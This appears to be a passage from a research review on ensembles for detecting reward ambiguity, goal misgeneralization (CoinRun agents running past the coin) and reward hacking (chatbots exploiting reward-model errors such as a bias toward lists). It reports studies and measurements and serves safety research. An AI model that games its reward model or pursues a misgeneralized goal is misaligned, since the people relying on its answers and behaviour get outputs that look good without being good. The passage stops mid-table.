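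*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the same problem "reward confusion" and treats it as one way goal misgeneralization can arise. Goal misgeneralization can also occur when the training reward is correct.

### When the people judging want different things

The robot experiments had a single true reward. In practice, many people supply the comparisons, and they may want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. High-income users, who supply most of the feedback, prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students.

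Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and value leaving the grant out at 1 and mentioning it at 0. The other 20% value mentioning it at 10 and leaving it out at 0. Mentioning the grant is worth 2 on average and leaving it out 0.8, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on them would therefore score leaving it out higher, by about 1.4 points. Now suppose the low-income users value the information at only 2. The average for mentioning it falls to 0.4, so leaving it out becomes better, but the comparisons stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average value, however many comparisons it has.

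They also work out what the usual method learns instead. With unlimited data and all pairs of answers equally common, it ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is the share of people who prefer an answer to another, averaged over all the other answers. This ranking can contradict a direct vote between two answers. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, another 40% in the order Y, Z, X, and 5% in the order Z, X, Y. Then 60% prefer X to Y. But only 55% prefer X to Z, while 95% prefer Y to Z, so Y has the higher average, 67.5% against 57.5%. The reward model would score Y above X because of how each compares with Z, which few people want.

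An ordinary ensemble would give no warning, because with enough data every member would learn this same ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train one model to output a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss when people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

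where $\Phi$ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an answer wins and loses against other answers in a way that no single score can explain. The model can then lower its loss by giving that answer a large $s$. This spread represents differences between judgments, so it need not shrink as the dataset grows. By the definitions used for the blurred animal, it is aleatoric until someone records who made each judgment or what they were asked.

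The test of the method used HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot conversations from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, people chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. The models did not receive the criterion used for each comparison. In the mean-and-spread version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, and 77% when it trained on harmlessness comparisons alone. When it trained on both, the text explained only 53%, so the method detected that relevant information was missing. A second version, which gives a probability to each of several possible scores, showed the same pattern.

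Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The second version did worse at first, at 32.1%. When they scored each answer at the 1st percentile of its range, its rate fell to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. They compared pairs of existing answers and did not train a chatbot on these scores, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work when a policy searches for high-scoring answers.

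Recording more about the people who judge makes more quantities identifiable. The PRISM dataset, which Liu and colleagues discuss, includes the backgrounds of 1,500 participants from 75 countries. With these records, a developer can estimate a separate reward for each group or person. The developer still has to decide, as Liu and colleagues point out, whether to aim for an average, a reward for one group, or some compromise, and more comparisons cannot settle that choice.

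### Treating a written reward as evidence

Ambiguity remains even when a designer writes the reward by hand, because the designer has usually checked it in only a few situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward only on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava.

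The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the training environment. Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights for each type of terrain and $w$ a candidate for the intended weights. Let $\tilde\phi$ count how much of each terrain the robot crosses, on average, when it follows $\tilde w$ on the training map. The probability of the candidate is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

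Here $P(w)$ is the prior, $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero for all of these rewards. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on the fraction, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as before. It does learn about dirt and grass, because those weights affected its behavior during training.

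The robot must then use this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose each dirt square has a reward of −1 and the candidate rewards for a lava square are −10, 0 and 10, all equally likely. A long route crosses eight dirt squares and earns −8 under every candidate. A short route crosses two dirt squares and two lava squares, and earns −22, −2 or 18. The short route's average is −2, so a robot that maximizes the average walks through the lava, while one that maximizes the worst case takes the long route because −8 is better than −22.

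Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. In one version, two sensors agreed about every square during training, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported the target, the same ambiguity as with the cow on sand. A robot that took the written reward literally headed for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The cautious robot also avoided lava in a harder version, where it received 50 raw measurements per square and nobody had defined lava as a category. It did less well when the written reward depended on a classifier's output, because the behavior it reasoned from was planned on terrain the classifier had already labeled. This made it harder to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched the behavior.

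Worst-case planning has the same offset problem as taking the lowest score from several reward models, because adding a constant to one candidate reward function can change which plan is chosen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured every candidate relative to a common reference. The best reference in their tests was the robot's typical behavior on the training map. Taking the worst case separately for each step also worked better than taking it for the whole route. As with the lowest critic, this can combine values that no single candidate contains. They think it helped because their sample of candidates was small and few candidates were pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

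*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the written reward as an approximation of an unknown true reward, but it assumes that the written reward is statistically independent of the environment given the true reward. Inverse reward design relies on the written reward depending on the training environment, which lets the robot tell which weights the designer had a chance to check.

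The original method handles only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and it must repeatedly solve a planning problem to compute the probabilities. It also fails if no candidate reward is close to the intended one. For example, if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would describe what the designer wanted. Even when the method works, the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would want, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer about such cases.

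## Can an ensemble detect that an agent has learned the wrong goal?

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if every reward it received in training was correct. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent acts competently in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Suppose a drone is trained to fly to herds, and every herd in training stood at the northern fence. If the drone later flies expertly to the northern fence when the herd is elsewhere, it has misgeneralized its goal. If it crashes in an unfamiliar wind, it has lost its skill instead. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a wrong goal might be more dangerous than lost skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

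### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates each level. The agent starts on the left, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so the agent could earn the same reward by trying to get the coin or by trying to go right, just as a classifier could label every cow on grass correctly from either the animal or the background. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

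It is hard to tell from behavior exactly which goal an agent has learned. An agent heading for the tall wall at the end of the level looks much like one that moves right. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to distinguish between these goals, and the results favored "move right".

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the color rather than the shape. In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned points. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

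In CoinRun, agents were much more likely to pursue the coin if just 2% of their training levels had it in a random place. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The wrong goal was harder to remove in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, then let it appear in a larger region around the corner. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the training data already contained evidence against doing so.

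### Why disagreement between policies can mislead

Disagreement between agents may not reveal a wrong goal if they have all learned the same one. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goals across several training seeds. If a developer trains five CoinRun agents with different seeds and all five learn to go right, they will all run past the coin without disagreeing. Resampling the training levels cannot remove this shared error because the coin is on the right in all of them.

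An experiment with a single agent suggests that an agent's uncertainty may also appear in the wrong place. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a CoinRun agent trained with the coin on the right could ask an expert agent for its next action. It asked when its action probabilities were unusually uncertain, for example when the highest one was lower than in 80% of training cases. This always improved its score on levels with moved coins, even when it asked very rarely. But it asked mostly at the far right wall, after finding no coin there, and rarely when it encountered the coin in the middle of the level. Help at the wall can still be useful if the agent can turn back, but it would come too late for a drone without enough battery for the return flight.

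Even if the ensemble contains both goals, comparing its members' actions is an unreliable way to detect this. Two drones heading for the same herd may fly around a lake in opposite directions if the routes are equally good, so their next actions differ even though their goal is the same.

Agents with different goals can also start with the same actions. If one drone is heading for the herd and another for a barn beyond it, their actions agree until they reach the herd, so checking for disagreement before then won't show that their goals differ. In CoinRun, an agent trying to reach the coin and one trying to reach the right wall both begin by moving right.

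Combining the members' actions can be worse than following any one of them. If one member steers 30 degrees left to avoid a tree and another steers 30 degrees right, the average of their actions leads straight into the tree. Following one member for the whole flight avoids this problem, but it doesn't show which member has the right goal.

A better comparison is how much one policy loses under another member's goal. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the best policies for two candidate rewards $R_0$ and $R_1$, the loss from following $\pi_0$ when $R_1$ is correct is

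$$J_{R_1}(\pi_1) - J_{R_1}(\pi_0)$$

This loss is zero for two equally good routes around the lake. For "go right" and "get the coin", it is the total value of the coins that the "go right" policy misses, even if the two policies agree on most steps. The calculation also ignores reward differences that don't change which policy is optimal, such as potential shaping. But it needs an explicit reward for each candidate goal, and an ensemble of policies doesn't provide those rewards.

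### Planning for several possible environments

Even without a wrong goal, an agent that ignores its uncertainty may generalize badly. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot that feeds otters. The robot can find the otters by reading a map of the zoo or by looking through the windows of each enclosure. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training favors the maps. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better, even though it was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

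Ghosh and colleagues formalize the problem as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent cannot see everything that matters about its situation. Here, the hidden part is which environment the agent is in. Each episode starts by drawing an environment $\mathcal M$ from the posterior given the training data $\mathcal D$, and the agent must act without knowing which one it is. A policy's value is its average over these environments:

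$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb E_{\mathcal M \sim P(\mathcal M \mid \mathcal D)}\big[J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)\big]$$

If the prior is correct, this equals the policy's expected reward after training.

A guessing game shows how the best policy changes. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. Suppose it gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and can make up to 20 guesses. If it guesses the most likely label every time, it has a 40% chance of being wrong 20 times, for an expected loss of 8 points. If it tries the labels in order of probability and eliminates those that fail, its expected loss is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. An agent without memory cannot eliminate labels. Ghosh and colleagues show that its best policy is to guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the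 probabilities, for an expected loss of about 1.7.

Standard training produces neither of the better strategies, because the agent can learn the correct label for every training picture and then has no reason to change its guess. In the paper's experiment on pictures of clothing, a standard agent repeated the same wrong guess on new pictures. Adding a fixed amount of randomness isn't a general solution, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

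Computing the true posterior is impractical, so Ghosh and colleagues propose an ensemble method called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP). It gives each policy its own resampled set of training levels, and each policy learns to maximize reward on its set. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any member gives it, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one:

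$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_i \pi_i(a'\mid s)}$$

If one member goes left with probability 0.9 and another goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy chooses each direction half the time. It does not go down the middle into the tree, but it might change direction at the next step.

LEEP also penalizes members for differing from the combined policy. The training loss for member $i$ is its ordinary reinforcement learning loss plus

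$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_s\big[D(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the reverse of a diversity objective. Ghosh and colleagues justify it with a lower bound on the combined policy's reward, which is high when the members do well on their own levels and a single policy can imitate them all. The penalty discourages a member from relying on quirks of its own levels.

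LEEP was tested on four games from Procgen, the collection that includes CoinRun. With four policies and 200 training levels, it did significantly better on new levels than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in three games and about equally well in the fourth. In the maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below the untrained policy's. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO in the maze game, but by less than LEEP did.

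These tests measured how well agents handled new levels, not whether they had learned the wrong goal. The epistemic POMDP can describe the CoinRun problem if its posterior includes both an environment that rewards the coin and one that rewards reaching the end. LEEP's posterior would not include both, because it consists of resampled training levels, and the two goals coincide in all of them. The penalty for disagreement would also discourage a member that happened to learn the other goal from acting differently from the rest.

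### Learning two rewards from unlabeled frames

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) instead looks for different rewards that fit the training data. It uses ACE to train reward models that agree on which situations earned a reward in training but differ on some situations from new levels. This makes the task close to supervised learning, with an image as the input and the reward as the label, so it avoids the problems of comparing actions.

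They first trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end. They then ran it in 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, where it moved mainly right. They saved the first 50 time steps in each level, at most 2,500 in total. The new data included no rewards. For each time step, ACE received the last two images, so that movement was visible, and a shaded bar showing the agent's action.

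ACE produced two reward hypotheses, one that rewarded reaching the right end of the level and one that rewarded getting the coin. A person could choose between them, providing one bit of information, by looking at two pictures, each showing a situation that one hypothesis scored highly. Armstrong and colleagues then trained the agent in the new levels for another 100,000 steps, using the chosen hypothesis as the reward. They also tested a "prudent" agent that received no human choice and maximized the average of the two hypotheses.

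The comparison included a simple policy that kept moving right and sometimes jumped. It often got the coin by accident, because a randomly placed coin may lie on its path.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over always moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% | n/a |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, maximizing both hypotheses | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
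| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right wall with the coin visible behind the agent, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stayed on the left to avoid monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin near them.

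The prudent agent's results show that having the right hypothesis can help even if nobody identifies it. The prudent agent may have done worse than the agent with the human-chosen hypothesis because its two goals conflict. If touching the coin ends the level, as in Langosco and colleagues' version, an agent can satisfy both hypotheses only by going to the right end first and then returning for the coin.

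The tests used 50,000 levels, so chance differences between levels would change a score by only about 0.2 percentage points. Differences between training runs could matter much more, but the paper does not give the number of runs. It also lacks an important control, because the ACE agent practiced in the new levels and the standard agent did not. This extra practice was only 0.05% of the original training, but a fairer comparison would have given the standard agent the same practice with the "go right" reward. Armstrong and colleagues also do not report how often an agent trained on the true reward in these levels would get the coin, so it is unclear how far 71.70% is from the best achievable result.

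Two of the five authors, including Armstrong, worked for the company Aligned AI, and ACE was then a proprietary algorithm. Daniels and colleagues published its loss function in 2025, but the CoinRun experiment may have used a different version. The experiment also covers only one game and one pair of goals, which a person can easily recognize in pictures.

The method needs experience from the new setting before it can reveal the ambiguity. In CoinRun, an agent with the wrong goal still gathers useful data, since moving right takes it past many coins. But an agent heading for the corner of a large maze might seldom pass near the cheese, and a drone may have to avoid mistakes on its first flight, before it has any experience of the new setting. Even unlimited feedback from the old setting may not be enough, since *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026)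 proves that such feedback can leave the reward ambiguous in another setting.

After someone has identified the right reward, the agent's training environment also matters. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to supervise an agent in the cheese maze. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4 Turbo recognized that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training. They ran the agent in mazes with randomly placed cheese, had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on its preferences. But they then continued training the agent in the original mazes, where the cheese and its location were still indistinguishable.

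This improved the agent's score on new mazes for seven of the training regions they tried. It did not help when the cheese was always in the corner, because going to the corner still meant getting the cheese. A better reward model cannot correct a policy if the policy is trained only in places where the right and wrong goals lead to the same behavior. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining the agent in the new levels.

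Armstrong and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had applied this kind of diversification to reinforcement learning. A limited literature search found no other direct test, published in 2025 or 2026, of whether a diversity objective can separate an agent's intended goal from a wrong one. In related work, *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that an ensemble of ten policies trained to imitate a teacher outperformed a single policy in a simple navigation task, but it tested generalization to new situations with the same goal. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) starts from a distribution over possible rewards and derives varied behavior as a sensible response to it, but does not use variety to discover which rewards are possible. The evidence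 for using diversity objectives to detect wrong goals therefore still comes largely from the 2023 experiment.

### What should an agent do when the members disagree?

If an ensemble reveals uncertainty about the reward, the agent still needs a way to respond, which it can learn from experience. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained a *meta-policy*, which chooses actions based on an ensemble's value estimates.

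In their main experiments, an agent chose between two urns of ten colored marbles and received a reward based on the color of a randomly drawn marble: 1 for green, 0 for white and −1 for red. They trained 20 value networks on these colors, then froze the ensemble and trained the meta-policy on urns that could also contain blue marbles, which the ensemble had never seen. The meta-policy received only the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's estimates for each urn. It could therefore learn how to respond to disagreement, but it could not easily learn about blue marbles in particular.

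The final test used yellow marbles, which were new to both the ensemble and the meta-policy. The ensemble's disagreement grew with the number of yellow marbles in the urn. The agent tended to avoid such urns if blue marbles had been worth −1 and to choose them if blue marbles had been worth 1. The same approach worked in a small grid world, where the agent collected marbles and either avoided or sought out a new gray kind.

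Grau-Moya and colleagues call urns with yellow marbles "ambiguous", but in this report's terms the marbles are novel. The meta-policy can respond to them only because the ensemble members' estimates differ. If every member has learned to go right in CoinRun, the meta-policy receives the same signal as on an ordinary level. Its caution also depends on which unfamiliar things it encountered in training. An agent that found unfamiliar blue marbles valuable in training will seek out yellow ones, even if they are harmful.

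In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) build caution into the planning method. They train an ensemble of reward models on familiar situations. To plan in an unfamiliar one, the algorithm repeatedly draws $N$ reward models from the ensemble, finds the $k$ under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy under the average of those $k$. Setting $k = N$ gives ordinary planning under the ensemble's average. A 1-of-20 policy ($k = 1$, $N = 20$) is optimized for something close to the worst case.

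A cautious setting can give weight to a reward that few members have learned. If 5% of the reward models in a large ensemble penalize an action, a random draw of 20 models includes at least one of them about 64% of the time. If no model penalizes the action, even the most cautious setting will not help.

In one test, an agent saw a handwritten digit and could either name it, earning 1 if correct, or ask for help, which always earned 0.25. It then saw pictures of clothing, for which nobody had defined a reward. A policy that maximized the reward predicted by a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time. The 1-of-20 policy asked 29% of the time when it planned for the whole collection of clothing pictures at once, and 89% of the time when it planned for each picture separately. Planning separately led to more caution because the algorithm could choose the worst reward models for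 each picture. A model that predicts low rewards for one picture may predict high rewards for another, and these differences partly cancel out over a whole collection.

On familiar pictures, the cautious 1-of-20 policy asked for help less than 2% of the time. On pictures of letters, it asked 68% of the time when planning separately. It tended not to ask about letters that look like digits, such as "o", "s" and "z". This is the same kind of shared error as with the letter "I" in the early tests of deep ensembles.

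The agent could also be cautious in a version without a help button. There, correctly naming a 9 earned 10 points and wrongly guessing 9 lost about 1.2, while the amounts for a 0 were 1 and about 0.2. On clothing pictures, the cautious policies tended to choose lower digits, which limited their losses. But caution requires enough training data. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, lower values of $k$ no longer made the agent ask for help more often, because the ensemble had not yet learned that asking for help reliably earned a small reward.

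Their driving test comes closer to true ambiguity. A simulated car earned points for moving forward and lost points for leaving the road or hitting an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, so the rewards fit two rules, that hitting an obstacle is always bad and that it is bad only off the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, policies trained for the average reward almost always drove at full speed. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some ensemble members had learned that collisions on the road were bad too.

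Here an ordinary ensemble, without a diversity objective, was varied enough for the agent to act safely. Such an ensemble might vary less in CoinRun, where different seeds consistently led to the same goal. The planning algorithm also needs an exact calculation of how well a policy does under each reward, a separate entry for every state, and full knowledge of how actions change the environment. These requirements, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues list as limitations, rule out most tasks as complex as CoinRun.

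### What behavior in training leaves open

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal definition of the ambiguity behind goal misgeneralization. A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two objectives $U$ and $\tilde U$ if both have the same set of best policies under every training condition. With $\Pi^*_U(\sigma)$ as the set of best policies for $U$ under condition $\sigma$, and $\mathcal S$ as the set of training conditions, this means

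$$\Pi^*_U(\sigma) = \Pi^*_{\tilde U}(\sigma) \quad\text{for all } \sigma\in\mathcal S$$

"Get the coin" and "go right" meet this definition if the coin always lies at the right end. Friedl and colleagues give another example, in which an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect and an AI system learns to predict the labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, predicting whether the code is correct earns the same reward as predicting the engineer's label. The two goals lead to different predictions when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

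They prove that if a training method could produce any agent that is fully capable in training, and the environment is ambiguous in this way, the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Rewarding the right behavior more often, or training more members in the same way, cannot rule this out. The developer needs another way to tell the goals apart, such as training levels where the goals conflict, a person's choice between reward hypotheses, or evidence from inside the network.

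The result shows that an agent can learn a wrong goal, but not that this is likely. Real training methods favor some goals over others, which may make learning a wrong goal less or more likely. In CoinRun, this preference led the agent to learn "go right". In the cheese maze, agents can learn a wrong goal even when some training levels distinguish it from the intended goal, so including a few such levels may not be enough.

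*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses this by changing how training weighs such levels. Suppose the coin is away from the right end in 1% of training levels, and an agent that always goes right misses it in all of them. The agent still gets 99% of the possible reward, so training that only approximately maximizes average reward may accept it. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the policy gets. Training that minimizes the largest regret over all levels would reject this agent, because it misses the entire reward in some levels.

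The paper proves that approximately maximizing the average allows goal misgeneralization, while approximately minimizing the largest regret does not. In grid worlds, regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomly varied levels, although they did not always find the policy with the lowest maximum regret. The method doesn't need an ensemble, but it needs levels in which the two goals conflict. If the coin is at the right end of every level the developer can generate, an agent that always goes right has no regret.

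## Do ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking?

An agent that always goes right in CoinRun has learned a wrong goal from a correct reward. A chatbot has an additional problem, because its reward usually comes from a reward model that makes mistakes. Training the chatbot to score well also trains it to exploit those mistakes, which raises the measured reward without making its answers better. This is called *reward hacking*. Researchers call it *overoptimization* when answer quality improves at first and then declines as the developer optimizes harder. An ensemble could help if its members make different mistakes, since an answer that one reward model overrates would then get lower scores from the others.

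### Why more optimization can make answers worse

Developers optimize against a reward model in two main ways. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, so that training maximizes

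$$\mathbb E[r(x,y)] - \lambda D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a reward model gives an undeserved extra point to any answer formatted as a list. Few ordinary answers are lists, so this error barely affects its accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when it picks the best of 1,000 answers, it will often pick a list. Reinforcement learning goes further by training the chatbot to produce the answers the reward model overrates. Lists become more common, until the chatbot's answers no longer resemble the ones people compared to train the reward model.

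Measuring this effect takes a huge number of quality judgments, which would be expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the *gold* model, and treated its score as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, used 90% of these to train smaller *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

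They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers, and any further search makes the chosen answers worse. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000, so it is more than a curve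 fitted after the fact.

Larger proxies and more training data raised gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. The KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a scaling law that accounts for the amount of preference data. It fits experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%.

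Part of the gap between proxy and gold comes from selecting for noise. If the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

points of gold score. With equal variances, that is half a point. The gain is smaller than it looks, but the gold score never falls. Since it did fall in the experiments, Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxies' errors were not all of this simple kind. An ensemble's average can remove independent noise, but that would not necessarily remove whatever made the gold score fall.

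### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of $k$ reward models into one reward:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i r_i \qquad \text{uncertainty-weighted: } \bar r - \lambda_u\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2$$

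The last two are forms of pessimistic aggregation, and $\lambda_u$ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement. The table applies the rules to three answers, with $\lambda_u = 0.5$.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad, but fools one member | 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Bad, but fools every member | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

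The mean ranks the answer that fools one member above the good one. Both pessimistic rules correct this, but no rule in the table rejects the answer that fools every member. The uncertainty penalty depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. The members also need a common zero for each prompt before their raw scores can be compared.

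### How much the pessimistic rules help

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They trained proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 46,000 prompts, and optimized a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. In some experiments they flipped a random 25% of the labels, because people often disagree about which answer is better. Each ensemble had five members, trained on identical data with different seeds, which determined the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples.

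In best-of-n selection among up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization. Using the mean also avoided it with clean labels, but not with noisy ones. All three rules improved the final gold score over the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final score. With noisy labels, training the language model on the members' mean reward increased the variance between members about 2.5-fold, while a light uncertainty penalty limited the increase to about 20%. Training on the mean thus drew the language model towards answers on which the members disagreed, and the penalty mostly prevented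 this.

The benefit persisted with larger proxy reward models and more data. Ensembles of five did about as well as ensembles of four in most cases, so a bigger ensemble would probably have added little.

These results are encouraging, but flipping the labels at random favored ensembles, because random errors do not consistently teach the members any particular wrong rule. Human errors can have a pattern, such as a preference for long answers, which every member may learn. The gold model also both supplied the labels and judged the results, so if it had a bias, an answer that exploited the bias would have counted as good.

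In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained reward models for summarizing Reddit posts and for a helpful assistant, plus models that check whether a news summary is factually consistent with its source. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. For example, the 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

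They used these models to build two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a *fine-tuning ensemble* all start from the same pretrained model, while each member of a *pretraining ensemble* starts from a different one. The table shows how often a larger reward model, trained on the same human data, scored the selected answer higher than one from the starting language model. All the reward models used for selection have 3 billion parameters.

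| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining ensemble, worst case | 88.3% | 79.2% |

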